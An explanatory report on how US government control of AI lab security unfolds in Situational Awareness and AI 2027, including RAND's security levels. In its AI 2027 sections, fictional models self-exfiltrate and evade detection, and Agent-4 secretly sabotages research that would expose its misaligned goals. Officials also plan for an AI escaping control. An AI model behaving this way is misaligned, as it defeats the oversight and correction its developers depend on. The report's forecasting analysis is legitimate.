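# State control of AI lab security in short-timeline AGI scenarios

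## What are these scenarios, and what does securing an AI lab involve?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. The companies closest to building it, known in the field as labs, hold the most advanced models and the unpublished methods behind them. In 2024 and 2025, several writers described in detail how AGI might arrive before 2030 and how the US government, indifferent at first, might then take over the labs' security. In these scenarios, officials decide who may work on the models, in which buildings, and under whose supervision. Security is government-directed when the state sets the requirements or supplies the staff. A company that hires its own guards and writes its own rules may also have good security, but it makes those decisions itself.

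Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. He treats AGI within three or four years of writing as a real possibility, and expects the US government to end up leading the effort to build it by 2027 or 2028, in a program he calls The Project. In the chapter on lab security, he warns that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He is advocating as well as predicting, so readers should weigh his dates as part of a case for action. He thinks a government crackdown on security is inevitable, and urges the labs to start early because a sudden crackdown would slow research more than a gradual one.

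*AI 2027*, which a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story told in dated sections. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style. The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies in a crisis. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Late in 2027 it splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The authors recommend neither and say their goal is predictive accuracy.

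The title *AI 2027* misleads many readers about what its authors believed. When they published it, 2027 was their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, were later. This can happen if the probability peaks in 2027 and then declines slowly over decades, so that most of it falls after 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Lifland's was 2031 and had moved to 2035 by January 2026, according to the group's account in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

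The authors are also more confident in some parts of the story than others. Through 2026, they mostly extrapolated straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They think events in 2027, when the fictional government tightens its control, could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than they wrote. Specific details are less certain still. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled putting perhaps 10% or 20% probability on the particular goals that the story's AIs develop, and said that any guess that specific is unlikely to be right. The same caution applies to any particular committee or security rule in the plot.

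### What a rival would steal

A lab's first valuable asset is its model weights, the file of numbers that a trained AI model consists of. Aschenbrenner calls RAND (2024), a report by an American research organization, the best public resource on the subject. It explains that weights are attractive to thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing, while generating about 750 words with a finished model costs less than half a cent. A thief who has the file needs only the computing power to run it and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the file itself may reveal. A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how Palisade Research, the nonprofit he directs, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

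Algorithmic secrets, the second asset, are unpublished methods for training better models. A thief can't run them, but can use them to improve every model it builds from then on, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls a "generative advantage". Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 (2 to the power 12/8) each year. Aschenbrenner assumes nearly the same rate, half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year. At his rate, a rival shut out of two years of progress would need ten times the computing power for the same result, and a rival shut out of four years would need a hundred times. He gives the same range, ten to a hundred times, for the advantage from well-kept secrets.

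Many thieves would gain less than those figures suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen recipe helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to follow it, and that other researchers sometimes find the same trick within weeks. Stolen weights become more valuable once a model can do AI research. Aschenbrenner concedes that GPT-4's weights, without the recipe, would not have done much for China. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% in early 2026 by stealing OpenBrain's Agent-1. Aschenbrenner therefore argues that labs should protect the secrets at once, because researchers are inventing the methods for AGI now, and should start work years in advance on the facilities that will protect the weights.

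How a lab can protect its weights and secrets depends on their size as much as their value. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, puts the amount a spy must get out in a month at about two terabytes for weights and one kilobyte for secrets. To move two terabytes in that time, a thief would have to send almost 0.8 megabytes a second without stopping. A lab can monitor for a transfer like that, or prevent it by limiting the bandwidth out of its data center. Bandwidth limits won't protect a kilobyte of secrets, because that is only a paragraph or two of text and an employee can memorize it.

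### RAND's five levels

Most of the literature measures protection on a scale from RAND's May 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. They interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from leading AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, from password guessing to military takeover. They sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. Each security level (SL) is the protection a lab needs against the matching class of attackers.

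| Level | Attacker the lab can withstand | Team | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | 1 person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers taking easy opportunities | 1 capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million |
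| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

From SL4 to SL5, the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold and RAND's claim about protection becomes more tentative. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, of which a top country can run more than 100 a year. For an SL5 system, it says only that someone could plausibly claim it thwarts most of the handful of operations such a country cares about most. The suggested defenses increase from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Nevo and colleagues judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time of writing and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security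 community.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the top levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. No inspector certifies a company's level, so ratings are judgments, and outsiders have rated the same companies differently. In February 2024 Ladish, who had earlier worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In April 2025 Dean thought Google might have reached SL3 for its weights. The paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) put every company below SL3.

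RAND has since extended the scale without changing the attacker classes. A June 2024 revision made only small corrections and additions. The July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets, ISL1 to ISL5, and relabeled the original levels WSL, for weights. *AI 2027* had already used WSL in 2025, alongside SSL for secrets, but its definitions differ from RAND's. A separate group, working with AI labs and government partners, has begun turning the top level into a working standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). It starts with the items that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

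### Clearances, sealed rooms and silos

Five terms from government secrecy recur in the scenarios. A security clearance is government permission to handle secret information, granted after a background investigation. US applicants fill in a form, the SF-86, that asks about things a blackmailer could use, such as debts, past romances and foreign contacts. Officials then judge the case by published national guidelines, which a RAND guide advises applicants to read in full. Ladish recounts that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million of these records and could then identify CIA officers posing as diplomats, because those officers were missing from the database.

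People with security clearances handle highly classified material in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which is a guarded and shielded workplace. The White House Situation Room is one, and visitors leave their phones outside. The computers in a SCIF are often air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. An air gap makes an attack harder but not impossible. Iran kept the control systems of its uranium centrifuges at Natanz off the internet, but the Stuxnet worm still reached them, probably on a USB stick. An AI lab is harder to isolate because its customers use its models over the internet. RAND's SL5 measures isolate the weights completely "except for production use", and in 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought that serving customers at that level still needed research.

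Siloing means limiting each secret to the few people who need it. During the Second World War, workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran the machines that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs without knowing what the machines were for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make siloing the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, because a spy inside one silo learns only that silo's secrets. They also note that siloing can hinder AI researchers, who often have to combine ideas from several areas.

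Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorized access steals or leaks information, or is coerced into helping an attacker. In March 2024 the US Attorney General announced the arrest of a Google employee accused of taking AI code for use in China, and Aschenbrenner says there are probably many more cases like it. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger. Clearances and silos exist largely to counter that danger, and Aschenbrenner lists both as necessary, along with SCIFs and air gaps.

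### Three degrees of state involvement

Governments can involve themselves in an AI lab's security to very different degrees. At the lightest, officials only advise: they share intelligence about threats, help write standards, or offer to test the lab's defenses and vet its staff, and the company may decline. A stronger form is the contractual requirement, where an agency buys AI services only from firms that meet its security rules. A firm that dislikes the rules can give up the business. Under direct control, the state's decisions bind the company whether or not it wants government customers, and officials may work inside the company to make sure it complies.

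In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and derived four options for AI. The first is voluntary collaboration, in which the government only gives advice. The second requires developers to obtain authorization before selling to federal agencies, and they can lose it if they fail to comply. The third is certification by an industry consortium, without state involvement. The strictest is a set of standards under a new act of Congress, with inspections, government break-in tests and the power to suspend a developer's operations. The researchers rate only this option high for the level of security achieved, and they expect it to burden industry most. It is a borderline case of direct control, since the state sets the requirements but the company's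 own staff still run its security.

The main argument for going beyond advice is about incentives. Ladish guessed, without much confidence in the number, that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent this much would fall behind competitors that did not, so even well-meaning managers have reason to stop at SL3 or SL4. However, Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could slow innovation, shut out small firms and weaken the American industry they are meant to protect.

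None of their four options puts officials into a company's management, but the scenarios do. In *AI 2027*, the White House expands its existing contract with OpenBrain in October 2027 to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit beside the company's leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, and backs off only after intense protests from OpenBrain's employees.

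## How does Situational Awareness expect the state to take over lab security?

In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that foreign spies will get everything the AI labs know unless the government helps protect it. A later chapter, "IV. The Project", describes the national program he expects to follow. He claims that labs protect themselves about as well as an ordinary startup does. He expects rival governments to make the labs their top espionage target once they understand what AGI is worth, and he thinks no private company can withstand a state that tries that hard. In his view, only the government can vet staff thoroughly, imprison people who leak and guard the sites like military bases, so he expects it to end up in charge.

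### Startup security and state spies

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that thousands of people across the labs could see the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or siloing. He says staff kept sensitive material on commercial online services that are easy to hack, and talked about their work at San Francisco parties. He thinks Google probably had the best security of any AI lab, yet one of its employees was accused of taking its AI code. According to the indictment, the man pasted the code into Apple Notes, exported the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Aschenbrenner says the man came under suspicion only after he did conspicuous things such as starting companies in China. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, had also published a security scale from 0 to 4, on which only level 4 would give it a chance against a top-priority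 state operation. Aschenbrenner says the lab admitted to being at level 0.

Some of Aschenbrenner's other evidence is weaker. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed, without giving proof, that China was downloading all American AI research every night. Aschenbrenner had seen OpenAI's security firsthand as an employee, but he also had a grievance. By his own account, summarized in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), OpenAI dismissed him after he sent its board a memo about security. Ladish's guess that most labs are at SL2 to SL3 implies poor protection against a state, but better protection than Aschenbrenner describes.

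The claim about espionage has firmer support, because states have already done most of what Situational Awareness warns about. They have broken into iPhones knowing only the phone number, tampered with computer hardware before it reached the buyer, and read information from the electromagnetic signals that machines give off. The FBI director has said that China's hacking operation is larger than those of every other major nation combined, and RAND cites testimony in which he implied that it has more than 175,000 hackers.

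All of this happened while AI was one target among many. Aschenbrenner expects that China will eventually devote billions of dollars and thousands of people to infiltrating the labs, and perhaps send special forces. That is more than RAND assumes even for its top class of attacker. In mid-2024 he thought the Chinese leadership probably did not yet believe in AGI and so was not trying this hard.

### Why a private effort would fail

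Aschenbrenner cites Microsoft as a private company whose security fell short. Russian hackers stole its executives' emails, and state hackers also got into government email that it hosted. He argues that AI labs lack what they would need to do better. They can't investigate their staff as deeply as the government can, or threaten them with prison for leaking. Much of what is known about state attacks is also classified, so people without clearances never learn it.

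Situational Awareness also reports an estimate from an unnamed person it describes as a high-level security expert. The expert thought that even if a company ran a full crash program, China would probably still be able to steal an AGI's weights if that were its first priority. The expert also thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take "more or less, a government project".

The estimate is weak evidence by itself. It is one person's judgment, reported second-hand with no method given, and "likely" might mean anything from 55% to 95%. It also covers only the theft of model weights, and only if China makes that its top priority.

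RAND's report is better evidence, and it partly supports the unnamed expert's view. RAND expected SL5 to require help from the national security community, so the report supports the view that a private lab would need the state's help against the most determined attackers, though such help is less than a government project. The report gives little support to the idea that a government project would bring the risk of theft below 10%, because RAND did not claim that SL5 would do so, and its experts disagreed about whether any system could hold off those attackers.

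The government's security record is mixed, as Aschenbrenner admits. RAND names several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released alongside the essays, Dwarkesh Patel asked why anyone should expect a nationalized effort to be secure. Aschenbrenner answered that only the government does this kind of work. That is a reason to think the government would do better than a startup, but it doesn't show that it would do well enough.

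### The measures he lists

Aschenbrenner says he can't fully describe what AGI security would need because he doesn't hold a clearance, but he lists some examples. The table sets most of them beside the closest measures in RAND's 2024 levels for weights (SL) and in the 2026 levels for secrets (ISL) by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Aschenbrenner's measure | Closest RAND measure | Level |
|---|---|---|
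| Air-gapped datacenters, guarded like the most secure military bases | Completely isolated network for weights, with supervised access for everyone | SL5 |
| Hardware encryption of models in use | Confidential computing, when available | SL4 |
| All research done from SCIFs | No remote work on secrets, and the highest tier of physical protection | ISL5 |
| Security clearances and rigid siloing | Cleared staff or an equivalent check, and nobody working in two top silos | ISL5 |
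| Regular tests of employees' integrity | Occasional tests | SL4 |
| Several people's approval to run any code | Several people's approval for sensitive access to weights | SL3 |
| Few outside software dependencies, and top-secret network rules | Software written in-house or by an extremely reliable source, and top-secret protection | SL5 |
| Constant break-in tests by the NSA | Break-in tests by people with experience of intelligence agencies | SL4 |

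The datacenters' air gap is meant to stop remote hackers, and their guards, fortifications and on-site response team are meant to stop attackers who come in person. RAND counts armed break-ins among the ways to steal weights. Aschenbrenner wants inference clusters, the datacenters that run finished models, to have the same protection as training clusters. He expects inference clusters to be larger, and expects labs to use them to run AI systems that do AI research, so a spy could steal the weights from there instead. In his interview with Patel, he adds that outsiders can hardly tell the two kinds of cluster apart, partly because reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error, uses computers much as inference does.

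This item is the hardest to reconcile with serving customers online. RAND recommended developing devices for that purpose, modeled on the sealed hardware that banks and others use to protect encryption keys. Aschenbrenner is less concerned with customers because he describes a period when national security comes first.

**Hardware.** Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the file to use it. Confidential computing is meant to protect a model's weights while the chips process them. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Aschenbrenner warns against relying on it alone, because attackers regularly defeat hardware encryption through side channels, such as a chip's timing or power use. He also wants extreme scrutiny of everyone who supplies the hardware.

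Under Aschenbrenner's plan, every researcher would work from a SCIF. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further for the most valuable secrets, with a top security level that includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Their experts disagreed about whether such physical measures are worth the money. Some from ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds questioned the need for soundproofing and shielding against stray signals, while most from intelligence backgrounds thought both essential.

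Aschenbrenner asks for lab staff to be subject to security clearances, constant monitoring, integrity tests and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He worries that a Chinese company could pay perhaps $100 million to hire someone who knows all the secrets. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had sent recruiting emails to nearly everyone named on the paper on Google's Gemini model. He thinks vetting is manageable because only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, even if many more need to know the general idea.

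Aschenbrenner wants several people to approve any code before it runs, so that a single spy or disgruntled employee can't act alone. RAND asks for shared approval only for sensitive access to weights. Because researchers run code all day, Aschenbrenner's rule could slow their work far more. He also wants to limit the outside software that labs use. There is good reason for this, since the experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study thought even amateurs could get in by tampering with the open-source software on which most AI development relies.

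Situational Awareness expects the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, to test the labs' security by repeatedly trying to break in, so that it finds weaknesses before attackers do. A company can hire private testers, but the NSA knows from its own work how states attack.

A rich company could pay for much of this list itself, including isolated datacenters, sealed offices for its researchers and a system requiring two signatures for every program. But it could not grant security clearances, order the NSA to test its defenses or fight off foreign soldiers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that some of the measures at their top two levels might need government help.

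### Why secrets need protection years before weights

Aschenbrenner prioritizes protecting secrets over protecting weights because the two kinds of theft would do the most harm at different times. He worries most about the weights of a future model, still some years off in 2024, that can do AI research by itself. If China stole those weights, it could start automating its own research at once, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would disappear.

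A method stolen in 2024 would keep its value until something better replaced it. Aschenbrenner thought the labs were about to run out of useful internet text to train on, a problem he calls the data wall. He expected them to get past it with new methods based on reinforcement learning and model-generated data. A rival without these methods would be stuck however many chips it had. Labs had published most of their methods until a couple of years earlier, which is partly why Chinese models were good. Now that they had stopped publishing them, he expected American labs to move years ahead unless the new methods leaked, which would be irreversible.

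Patel doubted that secrecy could hold China back for long. He asked why Chinese researchers couldn't work out the new method themselves if it fits on the back of a napkin, and what a spy could copy if it depends on the intuition of a few gifted people. Aschenbrenner answered that the basic idea is quick to explain, but a method also requires getting many details right and large-scale engineering, which he expected China to master without help. Patel asked why China could master the engineering but not the new method. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, and cited Germany's wrong turn in wartime nuclear research as an example of how secrecy can help.

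Patel also argued that several groups often invent the same thing at about the same time. Aschenbrenner expected a two-year lead if the labs locked down, and said even six months to a year would matter enormously once AI was speeding up research.

Events soon gave Patel some support. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as having competed with leading American models using about a tenth of the computing power, at least partly through better algorithms. Outsiders can't tell how much DeepSeek invented and how much it learned from American labs, so this doesn't settle the argument. But if DeepSeek worked out the method mostly by itself, stricter security would have delayed it by less than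 Aschenbrenner hoped.

### How he would stage the change

Aschenbrenner argues that American lab security has to stay ahead of China's actual effort to steal. He expected that effort to grow over several years, so he doesn't ask for the whole list of measures at once.

In the first stage, labs would adopt good commercial security practice without waiting for the government. Situational Awareness suggests copying Google's protection of customer data or the practices of secretive hedge funds, whose secrets resemble those of AI labs. People in the trading industry told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's advantage, yet some firms have kept theirs for years or decades. He thinks a private company could probably resist ordinary economic espionage this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that the early steps take little effort, since their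 first two security levels mostly follow standard industry practice and hardly slow anyone down.

In the second stage, over the following couple of years, labs would work with the government to introduce clearances, isolated datacenters and other costly measures as Chinese espionage grew. Aschenbrenner told Patel that this could work in principle if security always stayed ahead, but he expected it to stay behind unless the government set up a project.

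Situational Awareness expects the last stage to come between late 2026 and 2028. The government project would begin, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The government would help physically protect the datacenters, and the researchers would accept close monitoring and limits on leaving.

Situational Awareness predicts that if the early stages come too late, the US will face a bad choice just before it develops superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). The US could press ahead and let China steal the result, or pause, possibly for years, to build proper defenses and risk losing its lead.

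### What security costs in speed

The most common objection is that all this would slow American research and so help China. Aschenbrenner answers that the labs face a tragedy of the commons, where each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose strict security slows a lab by 10%. That lab falls behind its American competitors, while the whole country benefits from keeping secrets from China. Each lab therefore has a reason to skimp on security, even if all of them would accept the rules provided the others did too. He argues that the country is clearly better off keeping 90% of the speed and all the secrets than going at full speed and having everything stolen.

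Security increases the American lead only if it slows China by more than it slows the American labs. Suppose the American labs advance 100 units a year at full speed, and total theft lets China keep up exactly, so the lead never grows. If perfect security slows the US to 90 and China can manage only 60 alone, the lead grows by 30 a year. If China can manage 95 alone, the lead shrinks by 5 a year.

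Whether strict security is worthwhile therefore depends on how much it would slow American labs and how fast China would progress without theft. Aschenbrenner has good evidence for neither. His 10% slowdown is an illustration, and he doesn't derive it from the measures on his list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found their experts divided over whether strict security was worth it, but even those who thought it necessary generally did not deny that it would be a heavy burden. If security halved American speed, it would be worthwhile only if China's own pace was below half of full speed. DeepSeek's progress suggests that China's pace without theft may be high. The commons argument is much stronger for the first stage of security, where a small slowdown could prevent a lot of theft.

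Aschenbrenner disagrees with people who argue that leaks hardly matter because the US will stay ahead by being faster in other ways. He replies that China may be able to build larger datacenters, since it can add electricity generation more quickly, and may take fewer precautions, so it might win with models that only equal America's. The size of the American lead also matters to him, because the US could pause for six months to make sure a dangerous system was under control if it were one or two years ahead, but not if it were one or two months ahead. Theft by Russia, Iran or North Korea would also give more governments the same systems.

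### The form The Project would take

Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that security alone in some sense makes a government project necessary. He does not expect the Pentagon to put every AI researcher on its payroll, though he allows that it might. He compares the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons to the government's requirements. The labs, the large cloud computing companies and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts. The labs would more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leading officials.

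In the interview, Aschenbrenner described a range of possibilities, from a contractor relationship to outright nationalization. Companies might sign contracts, or the government might claim their computing power under the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defense. He thought the result would most resemble Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program in which the government promised to buy Covid vaccines in advance and private companies developed them. He said this would give private companies an unusually large role in a technology he compares to weapons of mass destruction. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them hold a finished one. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, no such merger had taken place by May 2026.

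The arrangement would still give the state far more control than a normal customer has. Aschenbrenner calls it "functionally a project of the national security state", and told Patel that intelligence agencies would at least have to run the labs' security. That counts as direct control under the three degrees of involvement described earlier, even if it is arranged through contracts.

State-run security doesn't require the labs to merge. The government could clear each lab's staff, guard its datacenters and test its defenses while the companies went on competing, and binding rules for all of them would also solve the commons problem. In the interview, Patel proposed something close to this, with several companies still building AI, consulting the White House before each large training run and getting government help with security. Aschenbrenner replied by asking whether the head of a private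 company would then be the one to launch cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters, not by arguing that such labs would leak. His case for a single project also depends on who should command a superintelligence, which better lab security would not settle.

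## How does AI 2027 tighten government control, step by step?

In *AI 2027*, the US government tightens its control of OpenBrain in February, May, August and October 2027. At each step, OpenBrain's best AI is much better at AI research than at the step before. *AI 2027* measures this with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which covers better training methods but not growth in computing power. With a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

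| Date | Best model and its multiplier | Change in security or control | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | Agent-1, 1.5 | OpenBrain moves from SL2 to SL3 | The company's own decision |
| Late 2026 | Agent-1, about 2 | None yet, but the Defense Department becomes a customer | Contract |
| February 2027, before the theft | Agent-2, 3 | Extra security requirements | Contract |
| February 2027, after the theft | Agent-2, 3 | Military and intelligence staff join the security team | Not stated |
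| May 2027 | Agent-3, between 4 and 10 | Security clearances within two months | Contract |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, 25 | Fewer internet connections, and wiretaps on employees | Government order, legal basis not stated |
| October 2027 | Agent-4, about 50 | Joint Oversight Committee | Amended contract |
| November 2027, slowdown ending only | Safer-1, 20 | OpenBrain absorbs its rivals' projects and computing power | Defense Production Act |

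### 2026: OpenBrain protects itself

At the start of 2026, OpenBrain has the security of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 staff, which AI 2027 rates at SL2. A year earlier, its executives' worst fear was a leak of algorithmic secrets. Now they also have to worry about the theft of Agent-1's weights, because a thief could use the model to speed up research.

OpenBrain aims for SL3. According to a footnote, about 5% of its staff work on security and are very good at it, but they have a lot to defend, and the company mostly blocks policies that would slow research. OpenBrain's computing power is also spread over datacenter campuses across the country, and according to another footnote, eavesdroppers might be able to tap the fiber-optic cables that join them.

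OpenBrain reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. Dean didn't expect companies to do this sooner because in 2025 they gained more from letting many employees use the weights than they expected to lose through theft, and Chinese models that anyone could download were already close to the best American ones. In 2026 the incentive changes, because a lead of about six months over China can grow by itself once models speed up research.

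The government is not involved in any of this. It has reason to worry about Agent-1, which can hack well and could help terrorists design biological weapons. OpenBrain assures officials that the model will refuse such requests, and AI 2027 describes no further response.

Late in 2026, the Defense Department starts buying OpenBrain's help with cyber operations, data analysis and research. The contract is an Other Transaction Authority agreement, which avoids most of the normal rules for government purchasing, and it has a "DX" rating, which puts the work ahead of other orders. OpenBrain announces the contract quietly. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that its authors aren't at all confident about this choice of contract and picked one to be concrete. In the current web version, the department scales up such work rather than beginning it. That fits the record better, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI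 had each signed deals with the department by 2025, according to Chatham House.

The contract contains no special security rules at first, but every later demand that AI 2027 traces to a legal document is added to it.

### February 2027: new requirements, then a theft

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which is nearly as good as the best human engineers at building and running AI experiments. The safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it tried. OpenBrain decides not to release it. Only about 200 employees, 50 officials and several Chinese spies among the staff know everything it can do. Many of the spies are acting under coercion, for example because they have family in China.

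AI 2027 bases its spies partly on accounts from people in the industry. In an interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security experts at major AI labs assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already infiltrated the labs. His account is second-hand and the experts are anonymous, but they have little reason to exaggerate their own employers' weaknesses.

In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute. OpenBrain's leaders think that only the executive branch could stop them, and that hiding the model would make matters worse if officials found out. They consider Congress and the courts too slow, too poorly informed and too divided or deferential to the President to be a threat, according to a footnote. They also hope for favors from the White House, which could cut red tape,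 help with security, override state laws and perhaps hold back OpenBrain's competitors.

Officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse at it than the best humans, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, and a staffer writes the President a memo with options ranging from doing nothing new to a full takeover. His advisers from the technology industry tell him that nationalization would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. He only adds security requirements to the Defense Department's contract with OpenBrain. AI 2027 doesn't specify what those requirements are.

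China steals the weights before the new requirements can help. Its intelligence agencies had been planning a theft since mid-2026 and thought they might succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its defenses. They passed up Agent-1 to wait for a better model, at the risk that the company would by then be too well protected. With an insider's access, they now copy Agent-2 in less than two hours. Russia also tries, but it starts too late and fails.

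A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House. The outcome is consistent with RAND's scale, because SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, but here a state used an insider in an operation it had prepared for months.

The White House then adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. Their first task is to prevent another theft of model weights. Cutting every fast connection out of the datacenters would be the surest way, but OpenBrain trains its models across several campuses that must constantly exchange weights. The team therefore closes most outside connections and keeps the links between campuses, with closer monitoring and another layer of encryption.

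### May to August 2027: clearances and wiretaps

Agent-3, finished in March, writes code better and faster than any human programmer, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. The President and his advisers see an early version in May and agree that AGI is probably close. They think the weights are safe for now because the file has grown to about ten terabytes and fewer fast connections lead out of the datacenters, so another theft like the one in February would take more than three months.

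A top-priority Chinese operation could still succeed, but the intelligence agencies believe their inspections and spies would at least warn them of one. AI 2027 gives little reason to share this confidence, since it was OpenBrain's software that caught the theft in February.

The officials worry more about algorithmic secrets. OpenBrain's researchers still work in an ordinary San Francisco office, and they go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. The government now uses the contract to require everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Officials speed up the investigations, and most employees get their clearances in time. Some lose their jobs, but the company can manage without them because AI already does much of the research.

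One spy keeps access and goes on sending secrets to Beijing. The spy is not Chinese, and AI 2027 suggests in a footnote that this person might be a victim of blackmail, sympathize with the Chinese government, or believe the secrets are going to some other country. Background investigations look for the first two, but the third would be hard to find because such a person could honestly deny any link with China.

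In July OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, to the public. An outside evaluator trains it further on published biological data and finds that the resulting model can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. The government concludes that terrorists who got hold of the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. The safeguards hold while the model runs on OpenBrain's servers, so preventing misuse now depends largely on keeping anyone from copying the weights.

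By August OpenBrain is progressing at 25 times its normal rate, and defense officials wonder whether a rival's six-month lead in AI could leave a country defenseless. The White House orders OpenBrain to cut its internet connections further and has the company's employees wiretapped. The wiretaps expose the spy, but Beijing already knows the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. China gets no more secrets after that, so DeepCent has to develop its models without them.

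The government also plans for emergencies that month. If America's lead shrinks, it could seize the datacenters of OpenBrain's domestic rivals or bomb China's. A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI escapes human control. The intelligence agencies fear what it might do alone less than they fear it finding protection with a foreign enemy. A footnote compares such an AI to the conquistador Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, allied with the Aztecs' local rivals and returned to destroy the city with a mostly native army. The government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for any datacenter where they detect something suspicious, which is the first measure they agree on to guard against the model itself.

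### October 2027: officials join the management

In September OpenBrain gives Agent-4, its newest model, day-to-day responsibility for the company's cybersecurity, since Chinese hackers are trying to get in and no human can match the model's skill. Some copies watch the network for intruders, others attack OpenBrain's own systems to find weaknesses, and others repair those weaknesses. But Agent-4's goals are not the ones OpenBrain tried to give it, and the safety team finds signs that it is secretly sabotaging research that would expose this.

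In October, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo containing the safety team's evidence. Members of Congress subpoena officials and executives, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about the pace of progress and the power of a single company, expands the 2026 contract again and sets up the Oversight Committee, which gives officials a share in managing OpenBrain. It tells the public that the company had been out of control and that the government has fixed this.

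The committee's first major decision is whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. Some researchers ask it to stop all internal use, because the whole project depends on a model that may be working against them. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

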